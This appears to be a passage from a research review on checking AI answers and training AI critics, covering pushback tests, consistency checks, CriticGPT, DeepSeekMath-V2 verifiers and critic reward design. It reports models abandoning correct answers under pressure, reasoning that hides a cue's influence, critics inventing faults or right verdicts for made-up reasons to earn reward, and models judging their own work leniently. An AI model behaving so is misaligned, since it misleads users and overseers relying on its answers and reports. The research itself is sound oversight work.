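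In a pushback test, a user disagrees with a correct answer without giving any evidence, so the model should keep its answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies the response as a hold if the model stays correct and a flip if it commits to a wrong answer. It separately counts cases in which the model withdraws its answer without giving another.

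Small models respond badly to pushback. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B abandoned their answers in 41.8% and 43.1% of the trivia conversations they had started with the right answer, while the same pushback corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. In Zhang's formula for revision, these figures give a harm rate of about 0.42 and a recovery rate of 0.13. At these rates, pushback would raise accuracy only in a model that was initially right less than about 24% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that empty challenges make models abandon right answers but do not lead them to correct wrong ones.

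Tests of larger models show that results depend heavily on the wording. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times. They compared each conversation containing a line of pushback with an otherwise identical one without it. This control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems.

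Most of the comparisons used moral questions without an answer key, so they measured how often a model changed its verdict, not whether it was right. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering an alternative, the increase was only 4.7 points. Haiku 4.5 had a larger increase after the mild question (21.7 points) than after the stated opinion (13.1 points), and Claude Opus 5 had no increase after either. Across the models, resistance to opinions was almost unrelated to resistance to questions, so a test with one wording can't show that a model resists pressure in general.

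The effect of either line was also nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were split than on questions where they all agreed. A change of answer can therefore be a useful sign that the model was unsure, but not a reliable one. In the three models most affected by opinions, about half of the total effect still came from questions that the model had answered the same way 21 times out of 21.

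On arithmetic problems with known answers, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any new work. A count of changed answers would treat the two alike. When a model gives up a right answer for no reason, its agreement with a user is weak evidence that the user is right. In practice, though, the reviewer doesn't know whether the first answer was right, so a change is a reason to check the question by other means, not to adopt the new answer.

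When a model keeps its answer under challenge, that is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. A model may therefore keep an answer only because it chose it, and may still give way later to a user or to another model in a discussion. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) pressed models to accept claims such as 2 + 2 = 5, using philosophical arguments about certainty and then criticism of how the models were arguing. Every model that had resisted the earlier challenges eventually gave in. Passing a test therefore shows only that the model resisted the kinds of pressure the reviewer tried.

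### Comparing answers to related questions

Consistency checks extend the idea to any set of questions whose right answers must fit together. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure proves that one of the forecasts is wrong, even before the tournament begins.

Fluri and his co-authors developed these checks for systems that are better than people at a task, where no person can supply an answer key. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level, on positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or mirroring such a position doesn't change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%) its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. A beginner could recognise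 these serious errors by comparing the two scores. A search that evolved positions to make Leela inconsistent found up to nine times as many of the largest errors as random sampling did, so a reviewer who finds no violations may just not have looked hard enough.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Bayes' rule links the chances of two events: the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, must equal the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. The researchers then told the models to write down the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often the forecasts clearly broke each rule:

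| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Same answer when reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the violations it targeted but did not help with the others. A developer who improves a system until it passes a known check may therefore not have made its other answers more consistent, let alone more accurate.

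*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the profit someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and offers bets at those odds. A bet that pays $1 if a party loses costs 40 cents. Buying one against each party costs 80 cents and pays at least $1, because they can't both win.

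They applied ten checks to a range of models and compared the results with the accuracy of the models' forecasts. The best check required the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both. Violations of this check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with forecasting error on two sets of questions. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that failed it more tended to forecast better. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes that check. Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

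Newer models pass most of the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested events consistently. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore used a harder check. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and a 90% chance that a claim from it is true if the source is careful, or 50% if it is careless. The probability that the claim is true must then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. If the model gives 85% when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent.

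Potash asked seven frontier models for each of these numbers in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Within every model, bigger gaps went with bigger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful because a reviewer can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

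Counterfactual probing does not show which of a model's two answers, direct or calculated, is more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself, the direct answer was usually worse, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the calculated answer was worse on average. The two answers can also be close to each other and both be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent of the seven models, but on the log-odds scale Potash used, its direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its calculated answers.

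Real forecasts are harder to keep consistent than answers to problems with all the evidence in the prompt. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself when it searched the news separately for each question. They compared several repair methods, measuring forecasting error with the Brier score. Asking a model not trained for the task to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but raised the error by 4%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and cut the error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. The evidence behind contradictory forecasts often shows which one to change, which the contradiction alone does not.

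### Disturbing the model just before it answers

The probes so far change the words a model reads, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, change its hidden state, the internal numbers from which it chooses the next word. They let the model finish its reasoning, add a little random noise to the hidden state just before it writes the answer, and then let it answer from the disturbed state. They measure the original answer's stability as the share of disturbed runs that give the same answer.

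Noise added early can disrupt the reasoning, but it has less effect later because the first words of the answer constrain the rest. A model with a strong basis for its answer should give the same answer despite the noise.

On school maths problems, stability alone classified Qwen3-8B's answers as right or wrong with 80.7% accuracy. That figure means little without the model's own accuracy, because a detector that marked every answer right would be as accurate as the model. Better evidence comes from the full method, which uses the noise only in training. It trains a small add-on to group internal states that lead to the same answer and separate those that lead to different ones. A detector then scores each new answer from a single run.

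The researchers measured the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For one detector on Qwen3-8B, the add-on raised this from 67% to 87% on TruthfulQA and from 58% to 90% on the maths problems. Across two models and four sets of questions, the method beat all competing methods in seven of the eight comparisons. Noise also worked better than editing the text of the reasoning. When the researchers made the training examples by paraphrasing that text, detection was no better than chance.

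An answer that changes under slight noise has weak support inside the model, but it may still be right. A stable answer can be a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly, a problem Feng's method shares. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which users of closed commercial systems don't have. The main tests used open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems.

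### Training explanations to predict answers

A reviewer who reads a model's reasoning wants to know what the answer depended on. One test of the reasoning is whether someone can use it to predict how the model will answer an altered question. Hase and Potts (2026) turned this test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

Researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. They record a model's reasoning and answer with the cue, and its answer without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers train that model on rewrites that lead the simulator to predict correctly. They also penalise reasoning that misleads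 the simulator, including reasoning that says a cue changed the answer when it did not.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it still agreed, but it wrote in its reasoning that the act would normally count as unacceptable and that it was adjusting its answer to match her view.

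The training made hidden influences much easier to find. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator's recall for answers that a cue had changed rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's predictions improved by only about two percentage points. Training also did little for cues that argued against an answer. Qwen3-235B's score on a measure that combines recall with the avoidance of false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

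When a prediction fails, either the reasoning left out something that affected the answer or the simulator misread it. A correct prediction means the reasoning was informative about that particular change. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and more general changes, so success with one is not a reason to trust the explanation about the other. An explanation can also be honest when the answer is wrong. In the doughnut case, the model still gave the answer the user wanted, but a reviewer could now see why and object.

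## Models trained to criticise

A critic is meant to identify what is wrong with an answer, whereas a counterfactual probe can only show that the answer has weak support. Any general-purpose model will write a critique when asked, but developers can also train a model for the task, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes many critiques, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the high-scoring ones.

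Training makes a critic better at whatever the reward measures, which may not be the ability to find errors. If the reward counts the faults a critique names, the critic can raise its score by inventing faults. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the critic can reject a bad proof for a reason unrelated to the real error and still be rewarded.

### Learning from planted bugs

The best-known early critic is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to review code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Its critiques quote passages of the code and comment on each. In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir, and ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT points out that another folder whose name begins with "safedir" would also pass the check.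 It then exaggerates the importance of some minor points, such as the code opening the file only for reading.

To create the training data, contractors took answers from ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug into the code of each one and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they also had to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

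The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it included trivial complaints or invented problems, and also rated it overall. A separate reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and its predictions served as the reward.

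Planting bugs made the critiques easier to judge. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. By a rough extrapolation, the full training reduced missed bugs as much as using 30 times the computing power to build the underlying model would have.

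Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones. To control this, McAleese and colleagues added a search when the critic is in use. The system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages quoted.

A larger bonus favours long critiques, which raises recall but lowers precision. The user can therefore change the balance between the two without retraining the critic, though McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best.

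### How CriticGPT compared with paid reviewers

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT made naturally, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar programming libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

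The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so these results do not show that CriticGPT beat the best programmers. The planted bugs also resembled the critic's training data. The natural errors were a fairer test in that respect, but an earlier contractor had found each one, so they don't measure how well the critic finds errors that people miss.

In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. Second raters working without critiques gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

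The critic clearly found some errors people had missed, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading a critique may make a person harsher. In about three quarters of the flagged cases, the person did not think the problem was serious enough to lower the rating much. Even a fairly good critic would produce this result if few of the "flawless" answers had serious errors.

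Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct, without running either.

McAleese and colleagues also trained models to predict only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. Asking for a specific fault can therefore reveal errors that a yes-or-no judgement misses.

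### People working with the critic

In the human-AI teams, each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit or delete its comments or add new ones. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without it.

In a team of a person and CriticGPT, the person mainly deletes the model's false comments. This raises precision, but a bug the model missed goes unreported unless the person finds it. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The human check is therefore most useful where false alarms do serious harm.

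The filter also lets some invented problems through. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. It also noted that the answers in the study were short and that each error could be pointed out in one place. The AI code reviewers that companies now deploy have to check whole projects, where a fault may depend on several files.

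### Right verdicts for invented reasons

Comparing critiques takes a lot of human labour. It takes less labour to have experts grade the work under review once, and then reward the critic whenever its grade matches theirs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began this way with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 problems from online contest archives and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts then graded a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).

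The critic, which they call a verifier, describes any faults it finds in a proof and then gives its own grade. If the expert's grade is *s* and the critic's grade is *s′*, then

score reward = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

An exact match earns 1. Grading a fatally flawed proof as perfect earns 0.

This reward is flawed because it depends only on the critic's grade, not on the faults the critic names. Suppose a proof fails because its seventh step divides by a number that could be zero. A critic that grades the proof 0 because of that step gets the full reward, but so does one that grades it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the third step. With only three possible grades, a critic could learn to recognise the general look of a weak proof and make up an objection.

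To close this gap, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique. It judges whether the faults named in the critique exist and whether they justify the grade. Experts first graded a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to match those grades. Its grade then became part of the critic's reward:

reward = format × score × meta-verification.

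The format term is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. The terms are multiplied, so the reward is 0 if any term is 0. A critic that rejects the proof for the imaginary mistake can now score 0, while one that identifies the division by zero but grades the proof 0.5 receives at most half the maximum reward.

The meta-verifier checks only the faults a critique names, so a critique that identifies one fatal error and overlooks another could still earn full marks. This is good enough when the critique is used to decide whether to accept a proof, but less so when it is meant to tell the proof's author everything that needs fixing.

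On proofs kept out of training, the average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the critic's grades stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and the critic had just been trained to earn high scores from it. Some of the rise may therefore reflect critiques that suit the meta-verifier better without being more truthful. Still, the new requirement did not make the grades less accurate, and a developer who tracked only the grades would have seen no change.

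Better evidence of the problem comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. They had experts annotate 888 proofs written by AI models and then asked general-purpose models to judge the same proofs. A rejection counted as well-founded only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts' analysis:

| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons | Valid proofs rejected |
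|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few valid proofs but accepted most of the flawed ones. All of these models now have successors, and the test was harder than everyday use because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. They also used a meta-verifier, which compared each explanation with the experts' analysis. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, but its task was easier than judging a critique unaided.

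Kong and colleagues then trained a critic with this meta-verifier's marks as the reward. Most of the proofs hard enough to be worth an expert's time were wrong, and a critic trained only on those could learn to reject nearly everything. They therefore used the experts' suggestions to repair some of the flawed proofs, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the roughly 2,000 that experts had annotated. How often a critic raises false alarms thus depends partly on how many sound examples it saw in training.

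*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) reports that meta-verification also works for images. Training worked substantially better when the critic marked a fault with a box on the picture instead of describing it in words, and when the verdict and the explanation earned separate rewards. Separate rewards differ from the multiplied reward used for proofs, so the best way to reward the verdict and the explanation may depend on the task.

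### Training on automatic labels

As a proof-writing model improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the grading of new proofs:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For every critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several separate assessments. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
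3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest grade that any critique gave, the proof receives that grade. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the proof receives a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The procedure relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. It replaced all human grading in the last two rounds of training, and the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements in the researchers' quality checks.

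If every critique misses an error, the procedure gives the proof a 1, and the next version of the critic learns that such proofs are correct. Extra critiques help only with errors that the critic sometimes catches.

### Accepting a proof after 64 checks

On the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues also used repeated checking to decide when a proof was finished. The system starts with 64 proofs of the same statement and writes 64 critiques of each. For each of the best proofs, it selects eight critiques, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a separate revised proof from each critique. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

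Many checks together can catch an error that a single check would probably miss. If each of 64 independent checks had a 10% chance of spotting a subtle error, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. In practice the checks come from one model and tend to miss the same things, so the real chance that all of them miss an error is higher.

Repeated checking also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly objected to 2% of valid proofs, and these mistakes were independent, only 27% of valid proofs would pass all 64 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 94% would pass. A rule this strict is therefore practical only with a critic that rarely reports faults that don't exist, which is what the meta-verifier was meant to produce. The critic that Kong and colleagues trained uses a milder version of the rule and accepts a proof only if all eight checks find it correct.

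With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs. The result remains good evidence that a model can check proofs written in ordinary language, although AI systems have since moved on from competitions to open research problems. For every problem the system solved fully, its proof had passed all 64 checks. But the three contests in this test had only 24 problems in total, too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass.

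### Judging one's own proof

Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The model could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it examined its own work less strictly than the critic did. Tsui similarly found that models correct a mistake less often when it is presented as their own.

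They dealt with the problem by rewarding the proof-writing model for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

The separate critic grades the proof. The quality of the self-assessment is the score reward, which compares the model's own grade with the critic's, multiplied by the meta-verification mark. For a response in the right format, the possible rewards include:

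| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correctly explains why the proof is sound | 1.00 |
| Correct | Calls the proof fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Names the real faults and grades the proof 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Calls the proof correct | 0 |

Training rewards the model for admitting a failure, but rewards it much more for fixing the proof before it answers. After this training, the model could revise a proof over several attempts until it found nothing more to fix. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the critic also gave well above average scores to the proofs that the model itself graded highest.

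In the 64-check search, the same model writes and checks the proofs. A separate critic was needed only during training. Using one model for both tasks takes less compute, but the checker then has the same knowledge gaps as the writer.

### Rewarding the improvement

Another way to train a critic is to have the model under review revise its answer after reading the critique, and to reward the critic if the revised answer is correct. This ties the reward to how useful the critique is, but it requires questions with known answers.

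Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, first showed why such a reward might be necessary. They trained an initial critic to imitate about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, it judged Qwen2.5-14B's answers with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% when that model judged its own. But the critic's critiques raised Qwen2.5-14B's score only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict by poor reasoning, and its advice was often too vague to act on.

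They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic earns 1 for correctly judging whether an answer is right. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer, the author writes eight revisions, and the critic also earns the share of them that are right. Because the author revises only the answers that the critic rejects, better judgement alone can raise the final score by leaving right answers alone. The table compares critics for Qwen2.5-14B and gives the percentage of final answers that were right:

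| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Imitation, then reward for judgement | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Imitation, then reward for judgement, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Most of the gain came from the reward for judgement, and the reward for improvement added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. With a stronger author, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a final training stage with both rewards raised the AIME 2025 score from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the other two scores. The training also made the critic better at finding the step where a solution goes wrong, which neither reward measured directly. On a test of this skill, the critic built on the stronger model scored 77.1, up from 68.8 before training.

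Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what happens when a critic is rewarded only for the author's results. They tried three rewards, which differ in how they treat the author's answer before and after the critique:

| Reward | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Right both times | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
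| Extra credit for corrections | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Critics trained on the change-in-correctness reward, or on the reward for a right revised answer, stopped the author from spoiling right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. This happened even though the first reward looks ideal for training, since its average is exactly the change in accuracy in Zhang's formula. A likely reason is that a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can avoid losses by recommending no change.

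Extra credit for corrections produced the opposite fault. This critic loses only 0.2 when a right answer is changed to a wrong one but gains 1 when a wrong answer is corrected, so objecting raises its expected reward even when the answer is probably right. The critic became aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but doing less to stop the author from changing right ones to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

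The solution was to train the critic to judge answers first. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for saying correctly whether an answer is right. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is right, and it is penalised for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On competition maths problems, the resulting critic raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4% and judged 85.2% of the first answers correctly. A critic trained with an earlier method, which rewarded it only for the answering model's results, raised accuracy to 53.9% and judged 71.4% of first answers correctly.

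Xi and colleagues also compared training a critic with training the author. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the author gave an accuracy of 49.8%. Teaching the author to correct itself gave 56.5%, only about two points below the result with a separate critic. When the 7-billion-parameter critic reviewed a much stronger author, Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

### Training the model that receives the criticism

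A model that receives critiques needs to act on the good ones and resist the bad ones. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains this model instead of the critic. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives a comment that challenges the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and then answers again. The comments come from templates and contain no facts about the question, so the model can't tell from them which answer is right.

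The author earns 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 point for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. The difference between keeping and abandoning a right answer is therefore 1.6 points, larger than the 1.1-point difference between correcting a wrong answer and staying wrong.

Across tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, this training raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the final answer achieved almost nothing. With that reward, the larger model corrected wrong answers on 3.9% of the questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 3.7%.

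After training, the models changed their answers much more often, although one might expect the penalties to have the opposite effect. On the chemistry questions, the share of answers that the smaller model corrected rose from 1.0% to 16.5%, and the share it spoiled rose from 1.5% to 6.0%. Its first answer was right on 50.5% of the questions after training, so its recovery rate was about 33% and its harm rate about 12%. By Zhang's formula, these rates would raise accuracy only in a model that starts below about 74%, though a more accurate model would probably have different rates.

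Since the comments contained no information, the corrections came from the author's second attempt. The training taught the author to re-examine a question when prompted, not to judge whether an objection is sound. Part of the improvement came from a separate model that decided on a final answer after the exchange. For the larger model, this step raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.6%, but also raised the share of spoiled answers from 1.7% to 4.6%.

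### Training without an answer key

All three of these methods depend on questions with known answers, but many conclusions that need review have no known answer. Planted errors and expert grades each provide a partial answer key, and the automatic procedure for proofs lets the expert grades cover more proofs. For essays, research reports and summaries, developers usually have another model act as judge.

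Xi and colleagues trained a critic model on summaries of news articles, using a reward model to score each summary before and after the critique. The critic's own scores came much closer to the reward model's, with the average error falling from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. The revised summaries also scored a little higher than the originals. Because the same reward model trained the critic and scored the results, the experiment shows that a critic can learn to predict the reward model's scores, but it doesn't show whether those scores are right.

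A judge that compares only the first and revised versions may also give the critique credit that it does not deserve. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this with a writing test scored by a model. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same texts with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
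| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement would have happened without any critique. The mismatched critique led to less improvement than no critique, so the benefit came from what the matching critique said about the particular text.

To reward the critic only for its own contribution, Kim and colleagues showed a judge the task, the first version, the critique and the revision. The judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the author model acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved. They then trained the author model to prefer its revised versions, which raised its score on the writing test from 72.3 to 76.0. The score was 75.6 when the judge rewarded the critic only for better revisions, and 75.2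 when it rewarded only good-looking critiques. With an untrained critic about fifteen times larger, the score was 75.4.

The gaps between the rewards are small, but human preferences support the use of a trained critic. On 50 writing tasks, three students compared texts by the author trained with this critic and by the author trained with the larger, untrained one. The majority preferred the first 35 times and the second seven times. A second judge from a different company, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same best critique as the first judge in 89.5% of cases. The reward therefore doesn't just reflect one model's preference, although both judges could still favour the same kind of writing. The experiment measured how much the writing improved, not how many factual errors the critic found.

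Kim and colleagues also found that the most useful criticism depends on who receives it. When larger models wrote the critiques, the judge rated them more highly, but the same author's revisions hardly improved. A critic trained with that author also helped it more than critics trained with other authors did. Retraining the critic as the author improved raised the writing score to 76.7.

In machine-learning research, an experiment can show whether an idea works, but running one for every idea is slow. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses a critic trained to judge ideas, and the model that proposes them learns from both the critic's judgements and experiments. For a 9-billion-parameter model, training with the critic gave better results in all three task categories than testing every idea by experiment during training. For a 35-billion-parameter model, it gave better results in one category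 and slightly worse results in the other two. The critic's judgements were still useful as a reward when training included no experiments.

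## From criticism to a final answer

The last step of a review follows a settling rule, which turns the conclusion and the criticism of it into a final answer. Each of the three main rules can waste a correct objection or spoil a conclusion that was right:

| Settling rule | What wastes a correct objection | What spoils a right conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The author revises | The author ignores it or makes a new mistake | The author gives in to a false alarm |
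| A judge rules | The judge believes the defence, or doesn't check | The judge believes in an invented fault |
| A group votes | The member who was right gives in or loses the vote | Members who were right follow a mistaken majority |

### The author revises

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each objection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tried 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer, without knowing the true answers, then accepted each solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Flash-Lite revised its solution once. All the reviewers saw the same 100 solutions, so luck in the first answers can't explain the differences between reviewers.

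| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Flash-Lite rejected the most wrong answers, but its six-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, found fewer errors but raised accuracy by 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Their final accuracies are too close to show that one reviewer is better than the other. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, since Flash-Lite rejected 35% of its own right answers and gpt-oss-20b rejected 2% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, accepted 98 of the 100 solutions and changed nothing.

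Most of the correct objections did not lead to a correct answer. After Flash-Lite's 41 correct rejections, it fixed nine answers, repeated the wrong answer nine times and gave a different wrong answer 23 times. The 27 correct rejections by gpt-oss-20b led to 12 corrections, three repeats and 12 new mistakes. *Detection Without Correction*, an earlier study that Tanveer cites, found a similar problem, with 53% to 94% of revisions still wrong after an error was flagged.

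A bad reviewer can also spoil few answers if the author rarely changes them. Of the 18 right answers that Flash-Lite rejected, it changed only three, and all three became wrong. In the other 15 cases it kept the same answer despite its own critique. If it had spoiled all 18, its accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it had without review. The same reviewer would therefore do more harm to an author that changed its answers more often after criticism.

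However, good objections don't improve an answer if its author resists them. Tanveer describes research by Yang and colleagues on 4,181 competition problems, in which a dedicated reviewer made more precise criticisms than a group of peers in open discussion (0.861 against 0.644). The system with the dedicated reviewer still did worse, because its criticisms were less likely to change the answer.

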